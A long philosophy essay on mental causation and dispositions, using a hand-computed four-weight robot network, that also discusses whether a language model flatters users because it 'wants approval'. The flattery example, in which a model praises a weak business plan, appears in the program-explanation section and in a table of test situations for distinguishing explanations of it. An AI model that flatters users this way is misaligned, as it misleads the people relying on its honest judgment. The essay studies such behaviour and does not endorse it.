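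Jackson's version of the argument is about the properties themselves. A lethal injection causes death by definition, but the substance in the syringe might have been harmless under different laws of nature. A fragile object, by contrast, has some property that would make it break if dropped, whatever the laws are. Jackson argued that if fragility caused breaking, it would therefore be a property that had to have a certain effect, which Hume's principle rules out.

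McKitrick finds a gap in this argument. Every fragile thing must have some property that would make it break, but that property need not always be its fragility. Fragility could cause the breaking in one object and not in another. Her logic is correct, but such a difference between glasses would be strange, and she doesn't explain why there might be one. She also doubts Hume's principle, which implies that something could be negatively charged yet have no tendency to repel other negative charges. It isn't obvious that this is possible. Sydney Shoemaker went further and held that every property has its causal powers essentially. The example of charge is persuasive, but it may not help with fragility or desire, since charge could be a basic property and they are not.

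A better defense of desires is that step 2 is false of them. Beebee (2017) argues in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists* that any sensible definition of pain mentions only its typical effects and is too imprecise to imply a particular yelp or wince. On a good day she can sit through a blood test without wincing, although it still hurts. Similarly, a woman who wants to stay dry may forget her umbrella or lend it to a friend. Her desire makes her likely to take it, but no definition of the desire guarantees that she will.

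### Block's argument about second-order properties

Block gave a version in *Can the mind change the world?* (1990) that doesn't depend on Hume's principle. A pill is sleep-inducing if it has some chemical property or other that puts people to sleep. We can explain why this second-order property seems relevant to people's falling asleep without supposing that it causes anything. In a passage that McKitrick quotes, Block said that its being sufficient for sleep is "perfectly intelligible in terms of this logical relation" and asked why we should think that a law of nature connects them as well. It follows from the definition that sleep-inducing pills bring on sleep, whereas scientists had to discover that opiates act on certain receptors in the brain.

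The argument applies only to the effect that appears in the definition. The fact that a pill is sleep-inducing may have other effects when people know about it. A hospital locks the pill away, and a lorry driver refuses to take it before work. They would do the same with any other sleep-inducing pill, whatever it contained, and these effects aren't part of the definition of "sleep-inducing". Desires can have such effects too. A manager who knows that an employee wants a promotion may ask him to work on Saturday. A man who notices how much he wants to be liked may start to distrust the compliments he gives, so that his desire affects his own behavior. But these effects all depend on someone finding out about the disposition. When people take an umbrella because they want to stay dry, they don't usually have to notice the desire first.

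McKitrick replies that finding one reason why a property is relevant to an effect doesn't rule out others. This is true, so Block hasn't proved that dispositions do nothing. But he didn't need to, because he asked for a reason to believe that they do something, and her reply doesn't provide one.

Beebee argues that dispositions are too easy to come by to count as causes. The pillowcases on her washing line are moving in the wind in a certain way, so they must have the disposition to move in exactly that way when they hang just so and the wind blows with exactly that strength and direction. We could invent a disposition like this for anything that happens. If the pillowcases' disposition counted as a cause of their movement, along with their shape, their weight and the wind, we would be counting the same causes twice. She thinks the same goes for familiar dispositions, and for mental states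 if we define them by their typical causes and effects.

A natural objection is that the pillowcases' disposition fits a single episode, whereas fragility and desire help us make reliable predictions. Beebee replies that "Fatal accidents cause death" is completely reliable, but only because we wouldn't call an accident fatal if no one had died. So reliability isn't a sign of causation when the definition alone accounts for it. To resist her argument, we would need predictions that don't follow from the definition.

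### What an explanation can rule out

Even if a disposition causes nothing, mentioning it may tell us something. Jackson thinks that fragility does not cause breaking, but he still considers it a good explanation of why a glass broke, because it attributes the breaking to the nature of the glass and not to something peculiar about the way it was struck. Suppose a customer and a removal firm are arguing about a broken vase. If the vase was fragile, an ordinary bump in the van could have broken it. If it wasn't, somebody probably gave it an unusually hard blow. Learning that the vase was fragile could settle who pays, without either side needing to know anything about molecules.

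Beebee says something similar about pain. A man who grimaces and says "ouch" may be in pain, but he may instead want sympathy or be acting in a play, or someone may have threatened to kidnap his cat unless he says it. If we say he did it because he was in pain, we rule out these other explanations. We say little about what was happening in his brain, but we do say that it was the sort of thing that typically happens in people who are in pain.

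We can learn more from a disposition that has several manifestations. McKitrick borrows Block's example of a machine that sells Coca-Cola for ten cents and takes only nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents). The machine has two states. In state 1, a dime gets a Coke, while a nickel gets nothing and switches the machine to state 2. In state 2, a nickel gets a Coke, a dime gets a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin switches the machine back to state 1.

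Suppose a customer puts in a single nickel and gets a Coke. "The machine was in state 2" is a much better explanation than "the machine had the power to give a Coke for a nickel." If we know the machine was in state 2, we can work out that a dime would have brought change and that the next person to try a single nickel will get nothing. We can also infer that an earlier customer may have put in a nickel and walked off, since that would have left the machine in state 2. Desires are more like state 2 than like the power, because how a desire shows itself depends on what else the person believes and wants.

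Philip Pettit, whom Beebee quotes, thinks it is important whether a state has many defining conditions, because citing such a state to explain one effect connects that effect with all the others. Beebee agrees that such states can explain, but not that the extra conditions make them causes. She invents the term "letter-maker" for anything in a state that typically results from her presence at her computer and typically makes a letter appear on the screen. While she was writing, her cat trod on the "k" key and so became a letter-maker. Being a letter-maker is defined by a typical cause as well as a typical effect, but the cat's weight on the key produced the "k", and its being a letter-maker added nothing. She is right that we can't turn a property into a cause by making its definition longer. The Coke machine example shows only that an explanation can be far from trivial even when it cites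 a state that we define by its effects.

### Program explanation

Jackson and Pettit proposed an account of how a property can help to explain an effect without producing it. In an example from their 1990 paper, a closed flask cracks when the water in it boils. One or a few molecules strike the glass hard enough to break a bond, and the crack starts there. The boiling does not itself strike the glass, but in boiling water so many molecules move so fast that one or another is almost certain to break a bond. If the molecule that started the crack had missed, another would have cracked the flask.

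Jackson and Pettit said that the boiling "programs for" the crack. They had in mind a computer program, which ensures that suitable electrical changes occur in the machine, while those changes do the physical work. An explanation that cites a programming property is a program explanation, and one that cites the properties doing the work is a process explanation. *Beyond Program Explanation* (2007) quotes Pettit's three conditions for a programming property, using an eraser's elasticity as an example:

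1. If an eraser is elastic, it must have some molecular structure or other that makes it so, and this "must" is not causal.
2. All or most of the structures that could make it elastic would generally produce bending when someone presses on it.
3. The structure that this eraser actually has does produce the bending.

The woman's desire to stay dry also meets the conditions, provided that her beliefs stay the same. If she has the desire, her brain must be in some state that serves as its basis. States of that kind generally lead people to take umbrellas when they believe it is raining, and hers led her to take one this morning. The account also fits a language model's partly random replies, because Pettit allowed that a programming property might only make the productive property probable. A model's wish for approval could program for flattery even if the model flattered only four users in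 five.

So a philosopher can accept that neurons or weights do all the causing and still hold that desire explanations are true and useful. We also learn from a program explanation that the woman would probably have taken her umbrella even if different neurons had fired, as long as she still wanted to stay dry. We would not learn this from a full list of the neurons that fired.

On this account, her desire doesn't produce her action. Beebee notes that Jackson and Pettit once described a property that is causally relevant but not efficacious as "perfectly inert". Many philosophers suspect that program explanation is just epiphenomenalism, the view that mental properties have no effects. Jaegwon Kim thought so. Demeter (2002) reports in *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences* that Kim considered program explanation much the same as a model he had once defended, in which one mental property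 "causes" another only because the physical properties beneath them are cause and effect. In Kim's view, mentioning a mental property in either model gives information about causes, but the property itself has no causal power.

Demeter argues that the two models differ. Kim's model needs a bottom level of physics where the real causing happens, since otherwise nothing would really cause anything. Jackson and Pettit's model doesn't need one, because it lets us call a property efficacious relative to a higher-level one. When a strike breaks out because a workforce is discontented, the desires of particular workers are efficacious relative to the discontent of the workforce, and the states of their neurons are efficacious relative to their desires. This weakens the charge of epiphenomenalism, because a wish for approval would be no more inert than most properties scientists study. But most people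 mean more than this relative efficacy when they say they acted because of what they wanted. Jackson came to agree with Kim that the models were the same, and he later wrote that functional properties "do not do any causing".

*Beyond Program Explanation* also objects that Pettit never explains how one property can ensure that another is present without causing it. The comparison with a computer program doesn't help, because a program ensures things by causing them. For dispositions, though, the answer is that the link holds by definition. A pill can't have the property of having some chemical property that brings on sleep unless it has such a chemical property, just as nobody can be an aunt without having a niece or nephew. But this is the kind of link that made Block doubt that being sleep-inducing has any causal role, and program explanation can accommodate his doubt without removing it.

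Beebee would rather accept epiphenomenalism, at least if we define mental properties by their causes and effects. She thinks we lose very little by doing so. The event that we describe as someone's wanting a beer can still cause him to order one, though not in virtue of being a desire. We can also still influence people through their minds. Suppose Sally is getting ready too slowly because she thinks her train leaves in half an hour, when it leaves in twenty minutes. A friend can point to the clock without knowing how to change the relevant state of Sally's brain directly.

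This is reassuring for practical life. But followers of Davidson want to know which of two reasons a man acted on, and they will hardly be satisfied to hear that neither did anything in virtue of being a reason. Beebee's practical point is also weaker for neural networks, because engineers can change a network's weights and activations directly. They may still need to know what the network wants, if it wants anything, to decide which ones to change.

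### When a desire explanation is empty

Suppose someone reads a conversation in which a model praises a weak business plan, and concludes that the model flattered the user because it wants approval. Their evidence is the flattery. It can be reasonable to infer a cause from its effect, as when a doctor infers measles from a rash. But measles has other consequences, so the doctor can also predict a fever and warn the family that the disease is contagious. If nothing follows from the model's "wanting approval" except that it flattered this user, the explanation is as empty as an appeal to dormitive virtue.

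Explanations of this sort are easy to invent, because we can make any behavior look reasonable if we are free to choose the beliefs and desires behind it. Sayre-McCord points out that we could say rocks want to make people happy and believe the best way to do so is to lie still and let gravity and slingshots push them around. Everything rocks do fits this story. Similarly, someone determined to believe that a model wants approval could explain a harsh reply by saying that the model was trying to look honest.

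Sayre-McCord also describes a case in which several explanations fit the same behavior but are not empty. A respected art critic and dealer praises a mediocre work by his own son. He may like it regardless of who made it. His love for his son may have blinded him to its faults. Or he may know that it is mediocre and want it to sell so that he won't have to support his son. These explanations have different implications about what he would have done in other circumstances. Only the first, for instance, implies that he would still have praised the work if he hadn't known whose it was.

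We can do the same with the rival explanations of the model's flattery. If the model believes what users tell it, and has no stronger desire that interferes, we can work out what each explanation predicts:

| Situation | Habit of praise | Wants users to be cheerful | Wants users' approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weak plan is the user's own | Praise | Praise | Praise |
| The plan belongs to a rival whom the user hopes will fail | Praise | Criticism | Criticism |
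| The plan is the user's own, and the user says that praise would be cheering but would make them think less of the model | Praise | Praise | Criticism |

The original conversation belongs in the first row, so a tester would have to try the other two situations, each many times because the model's replies vary. If the model usually criticized the plan in both, "it wants approval" would have predicted something that "it is disposed to flatter" did not. "It wants approval" would then explain the first reply as state 2 explains the Coke, by connecting it with what the model does in quite different circumstances.

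Beebee could accept all these results and still deny that the wish produced the praise, because we would expect the same results if the wish only programmed for it. Training may also have given the model three separate habits, one for each situation, that happen to look like a wish for approval. On the dispositional theory, a model with those habits would want approval only if it also sought approval in situations nobody had tested.

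## A network with four weights: which property makes the difference

We can work out by hand how a network with only four weights produces its behavior, but nobody can do this for a large language model that praises a weak business plan. Suppose a four-weight network steers a small robot that tends to approach water. We can change any of the weights, calculate what the robot would do, and ask whether it moved because of its exact weights or because it was disposed to approach water.

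The robot has a water sensor on each side. The input a is 1 if there is water on the left and 0 if there isn't, and b does the same job for the right. Each input goes to a hidden unit, meaning a unit between the inputs and the output:

h1 = max(0, w1·a)

h2 = max(0, w2·b)

The expression max(0, x) equals x if x is positive and 0 if it isn't. The network then combines the two activations into a score:

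s = v1·h1 − v2·h2

The robot goes left if s is above 0 and right if s is below 0. If s is 0, it stays where it is.

Let w1 and w2 both be 2, and let v1 and v2 both be 3. If water is only on the left, h1 is 2 and h2 is 0, so s = 3·2 − 3·0 = 6 and the robot goes left. If it is only on the right, s is −6 and the robot goes right.

Now raise w1 to 4 and lower v1 to 1.5. Water on the left makes h1 equal to 4 instead of 2, but s is still 1.5·4 = 6. In general, we can multiply w1 by any positive number and divide v1 by the same number without changing the score. So infinitely many networks have different weights and activations but move the robot in exactly the same way. Many others produce different scores and still send it toward the water. Here are some examples with water on the left:

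| w1 | v1 | h1 | s | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | Goes left, toward the water |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 6 | Goes left, toward the water |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Goes left, toward the water |
| 2 | −3 | 2 | −6 | Goes right, away from the water |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Stays put |

The same pattern holds for w2 and v2 when the water is on the right. So the robot approaches water on whichever side it appears if and only if all four weights are positive. If w1 and w2 are positive and v1 and v2 are negative, it avoids water. We can't tell from the activation alone which it will do, since h1 is 2 in both the first and fourth rows.

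It would be a stretch to say that this robot wants water, because it has only one way of reaching it and no beliefs that could lead it to try another. But the exclusion argument still applies, because the robot has a disposition whose exact basis we know, and many other bases would have given it the same disposition. Given water on the left, the weights were sufficient for the robot to go left, so its disposition to approach water supposedly did nothing.

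### Scarlet, red and proportional causes

In 1992 Stephen Yablo described a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Its being scarlet was sufficient, but she would also have pecked at a crimson one. As James Woodward explains in The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo thought that the target's being red caused her to peck and that its being scarlet did not. Yablo held that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including enough to account for it and nothing more. "It was colored" includes too little, because Sophie ignores blue targets, and "it was scarlet" includes too much, because she pecks at other shades of red.

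Philosophers often state the idea in terms of screening off. One property screens off another if the effect would still have happened with the first property but without the second. Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie would have pecked at a red target that wasn't scarlet. In the robot, w1's being positive screens off its being exactly 2. But w1's being nonzero doesn't screen off its being positive, because the robot would not have moved if w1 had been −2. So w1's being positive, rather than its exact value, is proportional to the robot's going left.

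This doesn't yet show that the disposition causes the behavior. Yablo thought that a mental property is related to its physical basis as red is related to scarlet, and being scarlet is one way of being red. Having these four weights is not, in that sense, a way of being disposed to approach water, because a robot with the same weights would avoid water if someone swapped the wires to its wheels.

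### Two conditions for making a difference

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, proposed a test that doesn't require a disposition to be related to its basis as red is to scarlet. A property makes a difference to an effect if it meets two conditions:

1. In every relevantly similar situation where the property is present, the effect occurs.
2. In every relevantly similar situation where the property is absent, the effect does not occur.

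Suppose a drug cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. Taking more than 50 mg fails the first condition, because 100 mg would not have cured her. Taking exactly 150 mg fails the second, because she would also have recovered on 200 mg. Taking at least 150 mg meets both conditions.

Suppose the effect is that the robot goes left when there is water only on the left. Assume for now that the two sides of the network always match, so that w1 equals w2 and v1 equals v2. If we hold v1 and v2 at 3, a w1 of exactly 2 meets the first condition but fails the second, because with a w1 of 2.1 the score would have been 6.3 and the robot would still have gone left. An activation of exactly 2 fails for the same reason. The disposition to approach water meets both conditions, because every robot with matching sides goes left if it has the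 disposition and goes right or stays put if it doesn't.

List and Menzies call this downward exclusion because the higher-level property excludes the lower-level one from being a cause. It happens when the effect would still have occurred despite small changes in the basis.

Which property makes the difference depends on the effect we want to explain. Suppose w1 is 4 and the robot has a lamp that lights when h1 is above 3. Water appears on the left, the robot goes left and the lamp lights. Having a w1 above 3 makes the difference to the lamp, not the disposition to approach water. A robot with a w1 of 2 could have the same disposition, but its lamp would stay dark.

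Which property makes the difference also depends on which alternatives are relevant. Suppose that the robot's memory chip can store each weight only as 2 or −2, and that all four weights are 2. Any change to a matching pair of weights would then stop the robot from going left, so the exact weights and the disposition each meet both conditions. List and Menzies prove that such cases are possible, and conclude that whether a property and its basis exclude each other depends on the particular system. Training usually changes weights in small steps, so a weight of 2 could easily have been 2.1, and it would be odd to ignore that possibility just to get the answer we like.

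List and Menzies take their main example about minds from Woodward. It uses recordings that Richard Andersen's group at Caltech made from neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach. A program used the neurons' firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Very different sequences of firing can have the same rate. List and Menzies therefore assume that if the exact sequence hadn't occurred, another one encoding the same intention would have, and the monkey would have reached for the same target. If so, the intention rather than the exact sequence made the difference. Their assumption is plausible, but recording neurons doesn't show what would have happened if one sequence had replaced another. In the four-weight network, we can replace the weights and calculate what the network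 would do.

Jaegwon Kim would not have accepted this as a reply to the exclusion argument. He was concerned with causation as production, which he thought was a stronger relation than dependence. His view is easy to appreciate in the robot's case, because the program multiplies the input by w1 and the result by v1 but never multiplies anything by a disposition to approach water.

List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained clearly what production is. If it means only that the cause guarantees the effect, a man who takes a contraceptive pill produces his own failure to get pregnant. Kim could reasonably reply that production must be more than a guarantee, but he would still have to say what more it is. The program doesn't multiply anything by "w1 is positive" either, so someone who relies on the steps of the calculation has to give up coarse facts about the weights as causes, as well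 as dispositions.

### Changing a weight and changing a disposition

According to Woodward's own theory, interventionism, one variable causes another, roughly, if someone could change the second by intervening on the first. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, describes such an intervention as surgical, meaning that it sets the variable from outside, suspends the variable's usual causes, and affects the outcome only through that variable.

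If w1 had been −2 instead of 2 and everything else had been the same, the robot would have stayed put instead of going left, so w1 was a cause of its movement. Changing w1 to 4 would have made no difference, but the theory requires only that some change would. Weight w2 is also a cause of the robot's movements in general, since changing it can affect what the robot does when the water is on the right. But it was not a cause of this movement, because no change to w2 would have made a difference with water only on the left.

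Woodward is also less strict about proportionality than Yablo was. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober imagined a quantity X that determines another quantity Y, where Y is 6 if X is either 3 or 22. If X is in fact 3, it seems wrong to deny that this caused Y to be 6 just because 22 would have done so too. Woodward agrees, and on The Brains Blog he distinguishes claiming a dependence that doesn't exist from omitting a real one. It is false that Sophie pecked because the target was colored. The claim that she pecked because it was scarlet leaves out the other shades of red, but that doesn't make it false. By the same reasoning, the robot went left because w1 was 2, though it is more informative to say that w1 was positive.

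It is less clear that we can intervene on the robot's disposition. We can make the robot avoid water by making v1 and v2 negative, but this changes the weights, which also affect the movement. An intervention on the disposition must not affect the movement except through the disposition. If we can't change the disposition without also affecting the movement through the weights, Woodward's own theory implies that the disposition causes nothing. Michael Baumgartner used this argument against the philosophers who hoped interventionism would show that mental states can be causes.

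Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, rejects the demand. In his view, an intervention on a higher-level property must also change the property's basis, and that basis is not a confounder, an outside factor that spoils an experiment. Someone who heats a gas to see whether its pressure rises can't avoid changing how its molecules move, and nobody would say this ruins the test. Woodward also requires the variables in a causal model to be independently fixable, meaning we could set them in any combination. Unless we rewire the robot, we can't make all four weights positive and also make it avoid water. So its weights and its disposition don't belong in the same model, and we shouldn't treat them as rival causes of the movement.

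Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, grant him independent fixability and argue that the problem returns anyway. Applied to the robot, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that the disposition causes the movement. Then there is a causal model that contains the disposition but not the weights, and in it an intervention on the disposition changes the movement.
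2. Replace the disposition in that model with the weights. Nobody can change the disposition without changing the weights, so an intervention on the weights also changes the movement. The weights are therefore a cause of the movement too.
3. For the same reason, whatever changes the disposition also changes the weights.
4. So anything that intervenes on the disposition also affects the movement through the weights, and it is not a proper intervention after all.

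This version of the argument doesn't assume that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, and it doesn't rule out effects that regularly have two causes. Gebharter and Sekatskaya suggest avoiding its conclusion by supposing that a physical basis makes a mental property probable but doesn't guarantee it. That won't work for the robot, because whether it approaches water follows arithmetically from its weights and wiring.

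But step 4 treats the weights as a separate route to the movement, and Woodward denies that they are one. Stern and Eva (2020), in *Antireductionist Interventionism*, make a related objection to an earlier argument by Gebharter that uses causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Under the usual rules for these graphs, every correlation is explained by a causal connection. If we put the robot's weights and its disposition in one graph, we would have to conclude that one causes the other or that they have a common cause, when in fact the weights are the disposition's basis. Stern and Eva therefore revise the rules for systems with more than one level and argue that the revised rules allow for higher-level causes.

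Weslake thinks the best version of interventionism does imply that the exclusion principle is false, but he also thinks the reason it does so reveals a weakness in the theory. All these philosophers could agree about which weights would send the robot left, but they disagree about whether a disposition and its basis are one route to the movement or two, and no experiment on the robot would settle that.

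### What people say when asked

Kim claimed that his argument arose from "a perfectly intuitive and ordinary understanding of the causal relation." Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo, in *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, tested this claim online with participants in the United States. Because many people doubt that minds are physical, they wrote stories about imaginary plants and rocks instead of asking about minds.

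In one story, lizards that eat a plant called a yorgi get arteritis, a harmless condition of the arteries. Some participants read that all yorgis are made of heavy "alpha-molecules," which bump against the lizards' arteries and crack their linings. Other participants read that some yorgis are made of alpha-molecules and some of sharp "beta-molecules," which tear the linings. In both versions, a lizard then eats a yorgi made of alpha-molecules and gets arteritis. The story about rocks had the same structure, with particles in place of molecules.

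In the first experiment, each of 68 participants read one of the stories and chose between two answers. In the plant story, the answers were that the plant caused arteritis because it was a yorgi or because it was made of alpha-molecules. If people shared Kim's view, those who had read about two kinds of molecule or particle should have preferred the second answer, but they showed no significant preference. Participants who had read about only one kind did mostly choose the second answer.

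The second experiment allowed its 322 participants to say that both answers were true. Some read the plant story and others read about rocks that make a buzzing sound. The wording also varied, so that some people judged why the plant or rock "made the difference" to the effect, others why it "caused" it, and others why it "physically produced" it. The third experiment had 218 participants and used only the plant story. In its two-molecule version there were also two kinds of arteritis, each produced by one kind of molecule, and participants had to say what caused the tiny holes in one lizard's arteries. These are the percentages among people who had read about two kinds of molecule or particle and agreed that the plant or rock is nothing more than what it is made of. The figures for the second experiment combine the two stories:

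| Effect | Wording | Only its being that kind of plant or rock | Only its molecules or particles | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arteritis or buzzing (second experiment) | Made the difference | 22.6 | 22.6 | 54.8 |
| Arteritis or buzzing (second experiment) | Caused | 20.0 | 10.0 | 70.0 |
| Arteritis or buzzing (second experiment) | Physically produced | 9.7 | 12.9 | 77.4 |
| Tiny holes (third experiment) | Made the difference | 0.0 | 65.2 | 34.8 |
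| Tiny holes (third experiment) | Caused | 8.0 | 64.0 | 28.0 |
| Tiny holes (third experiment) | Physically produced | 5.9 | 70.6 | 23.5 |

In the second experiment, most people accepted both causes, even when the question was about physical production. This counts against Kim's claim about intuition and also against downward exclusion, which fewer than a quarter chose. Most people named the molecules alone as the cause of the tiny holes, which only one of the two molecules produces. People seem to treat the arteritis and the buzzing like the robot's going left and the holes like its lamp, except that they also tend to count the exact basis as a cause of the arteritis and the buzzing.

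The stories mentioned only two possible bases and explained how each worked. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that people might be less inclined to name the basis if there were many possible ones. A bigger limitation is that being a yorgi is not a disposition to cause arteritis, so someone could accept it as a cause and still hesitate to call fragility or a wish for approval a cause.

### "All four weights are positive"

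If we accept List and Menzies's test, the exact weights did not make the robot go left, but it doesn't follow that the disposition did. In a network of this design, the robot is disposed to approach water if and only if all four weights are positive, so the fact that they are all positive passes the test whenever the disposition does. Someone who thinks dispositions cause nothing can say that this coarser fact about the weights is the causal basis, and that it alone made the robot go left.

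Robots of other designs could approach water too. For example, a network without hidden units could compute s = 3a − 3b, and it would not have four weights. If such robots are relevant alternatives, "all four weights are positive" fails the second condition, while the disposition still passes. But we wanted to know why this robot went left, and it is hard to see why it matters what would have happened with a different network. The opponent could also cite a longer fact, that either all four weights are positive or the robot has some other design that would send it toward water.

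That retreat relies on a known weakness of proportionality. Sophie would also have pecked if someone had fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. If a cause should be no more specific than its effect requires, then the cause of her pecking was apparently that she saw a red target or was fed or had her chin tickled or had her cerebellum stimulated. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* surveys attempts to avoid this result. One is to prefer natural properties, those that correspond to real divisions in the world. Another is to require that the various ways of having a property resemble one another. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, balances a cause's proportionality against how disjunctive it is.

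These proposals may rule out the long list of designs, but they don't rule out "all four weights are positive," which is simple and unified. They may even favor it over a disposition shared by robots with little in common inside. Brian Weatherson's view is more favorable to the disposition, because he thinks we should judge unity from the standpoint of the science giving the explanation. A psychologist could then treat wanting company as one thing without checking whether everyone's neurons are alike.

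A further worry is that a property can pass a counterfactual test just by accompanying the property that causes the effect. A coin's size and shape cause it to make a certain sound when it hits the floor. Coins of each value have a standard size and shape, so a coin with a different value would have made a different sound, but nobody thinks the value caused the sound. Perhaps the positive weights likewise cause the behavior, and the disposition to approach water merely accompanies them.

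If we made another coin of the same size and shape but assigned it a different value, it would make the same sound. We can separate the robot's disposition from its positive weights by swapping the wires to its wheels. All four weights are still positive, but the robot now avoids water. So the robot's movement changes with its disposition, which was not true of the coin's sound and its value. This would be good evidence that the disposition makes the difference if the result could have been otherwise. But we count a robot as disposed to approach water only if it would approach water in suitable conditions, so its movement was bound to change with its disposition.

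### Dependence that holds by definition

If a woman's husband had not died, she would not have become a widow. But his death doesn't cause her to be a widow in the way it causes her to grieve. A theory that explains causation by what would have happened otherwise therefore needs some way to exclude connections that hold by definition.

Ned Block thought functionalists could avoid his objection about sleeping pills by adopting a counterfactual theory of causal relevance. Rellihan (2024), in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation*, argues that this doesn't work, because a counterfactual theory needs Woodward's independent fixability to ensure that causes are distinct from their effects. Functionalists hold that being in pain is having some state or other that plays a certain causal role, which makes pain much like a disposition. In people, the firing of certain nerve fibers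 may play that role. The firing is distinct from the wincing it causes, but it plays the role only because of its connections to the rest of the nervous system. Whatever is enough for someone to be in pain must include those connections, and some of them lead to wincing. So pain, unlike the firing, may not be distinct enough from wincing to cause it.

In the robot, the activation of h1 corresponds to the firing. The disposition also requires suitable values of v1 and v2 and the right wires to the wheels, so it includes part of the route to the movement. This is a serious objection, but an ordinary disposition is tied more loosely than that to what happens on any one occasion. If a child drags the robot away from the water, its weights and wiring don't change, and it is still disposed to approach water, just as a packed glass is still fragile. So we can fix the disposition and the movement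 separately on a single occasion, though only by overriding the wheels.

Rellihan's other objection uses a condition that Woodward calls conditional irrelevance. Once we know the value of a higher-level variable, further details about its basis should make no difference to the effect. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container meets this condition, since once we know the temperature, how each molecule is moving makes no further difference to the pressure of the gas.

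So far the two sides of the network have matched. Suppose they don't have to, and we change only w2, from 2 to −2. The robot no longer goes to water on the right, so it isn't disposed to approach water on whichever side it appears. But it still goes left when the water is on the left. Among robots without the disposition, some go left and others don't, depending on their weights. So the disposition fails both conditional irrelevance and List and Menzies's second condition. Rellihan thinks cases like this are the norm, because cutting one connection in a network rarely disrupts distant parts of it.

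A narrower disposition, to go left when there is water on the left, passes both tests, and one could say that it made the difference. But if we invoke a separate disposition for every movement, these dispositions start to look like the one Helen Beebee invented for her pillowcases. Citing a desire is useful largely because one desire can explain many different actions. A broad disposition makes a difference to a single movement only if losing one of its parts means losing the others, and this depends on how the system is built. If water on either side activated the same hidden unit, and the network worked out the direction separately, setting that unit's incoming weights to zero would remove both responses.

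### Is a weight a categorical property?

We have seen that a weight, as the strength of a connection, looks like a disposition itself. This makes the exclusion argument less persuasive, since it is most persuasive when we picture the weights as solid structure, like the shape of a key, and the disposition as a mere summary of what the structure does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares functional states to nodes in a network, which consist only of their potential causal relations to other nodes. It contrasts them with whatever occupies the nodes, which also has intrinsic properties. The robot's weights and activations are more like nodes than occupants. We can't tell from the equations what they are made of, and a person could calculate the score with a pencil and steer the robot by remote control.

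"Weight" can also mean a number as a computer stores it, which is a better candidate for a categorical property. In the usual 32-digit binary format, a computer stores 2 as a 0, then a 1, then thirty 0s. It stores −2 the same way, except that the first digit, which records the sign, is a 1. So if no weight is zero, whether the robot approaches water depends only on four binary digits, the first digit of each weight. In a common type of memory chip, each digit is a larger or smaller charge in a cell.

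Those four charges can't be the whole causal basis. Another chip might read a large charge as 0 and a small one as 1. If its cells held the same charges as the first chip's, it would read every weight as negative, and the robot would not respond to water. The basis therefore has to include the circuits that read the memory, do the multiplication and drive the wheels. The basis could instead be the weights in the first sense, as strengths of connections, since a causal basis only has to be sufficient for the response when the stimulus occurs. But then the basis is itself a set of dispositions, which brings back the earlier difficulty for anyone who holds that the weights cause the behavior and the wish doesn't.

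The exact basis doesn't make the difference in the hardware either. A memory cell can hold thousands of electrons, and the chip reads the same digit if there are a few more or a few fewer. So the exact number of electrons fails List and Menzies's second condition, just as the exact weight did. The digit depends on which side of a certain level the charge is on. That is a fact about an amount of charge, but the only reason to single out that level is how the circuit responds to it.

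## A thermostat: causes that set a system up and causes that set it off

A memory chip treats charges above a certain level differently from charges below it because engineers designed its circuits to do so. Someone who wants to know why the robot approaches water might reasonably ask about those engineers and about whoever gave it four positive weights. Fred Dretske argued in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* that beliefs and desires are answers to questions of this kind. As Jaegwon Kim notes in *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior*, Dretske agreed with Donald Davidson that reasons explain behavior by causing it. But he thought philosophers had not clearly described how they cause it.

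Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the idea with the thermostat in his house, which turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Dretske calls the drop the triggering cause because it sets the process off. But the drop doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine. The thermostat turns on the heater because somebody connected the two. Dretske calls connecting them the structuring cause, because it set the thermostat up to respond to a drop in temperature this way.

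A strange setup makes it easier to see that these are separate questions. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, imagine sitting in a friend's house on a warm day when his garage door opens. The heat has bent a metal strip in the thermostat, closing a circuit that starts the door's motor. A visitor could learn every physical detail and still wonder why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps opening the door cools the house or lets the dog out in hot weather, or perhaps somebody did it as a joke.

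Whoever installed Ludwig's thermostat is also a cause of the heater coming on tonight, because the cold would not have turned it on if the thermostat had not been connected. The installer's movements are a structuring cause of the heater coming on, but they are a triggering cause of the thermostat becoming connected. So an event is a structuring cause only in relation to a particular effect.

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the computer's hardware and programming are the structuring causes. These are still present when the cursor moves, whereas the structuring cause of the heater's coming on is something the installer did in the past, and this difference matters for desires.

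### Behavior as a process

If Clyde pushes Bonnie's arm, her arm moves but she hasn't moved it. Dretske thought this was because the main cause of the movement lay outside her. He concluded that a piece of behavior is a process in which an inner state causes a movement, rather than the movement itself. When a pupil raises her hand to get the teacher's attention, her behavior is her belief and desire causing her hand to go up, and the hand's going up is only the last part of it.

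Dretske then had to explain how an inner state could cause a movement because of what the state means. His model was a rat that learns to press a lever for food, which it can get only when a light is on:

1. When the light comes on, a certain state of the rat's brain occurs. Call it C. Since C reliably occurs when the light is on, it indicates the light, much as an unusually wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of vigorous growth.
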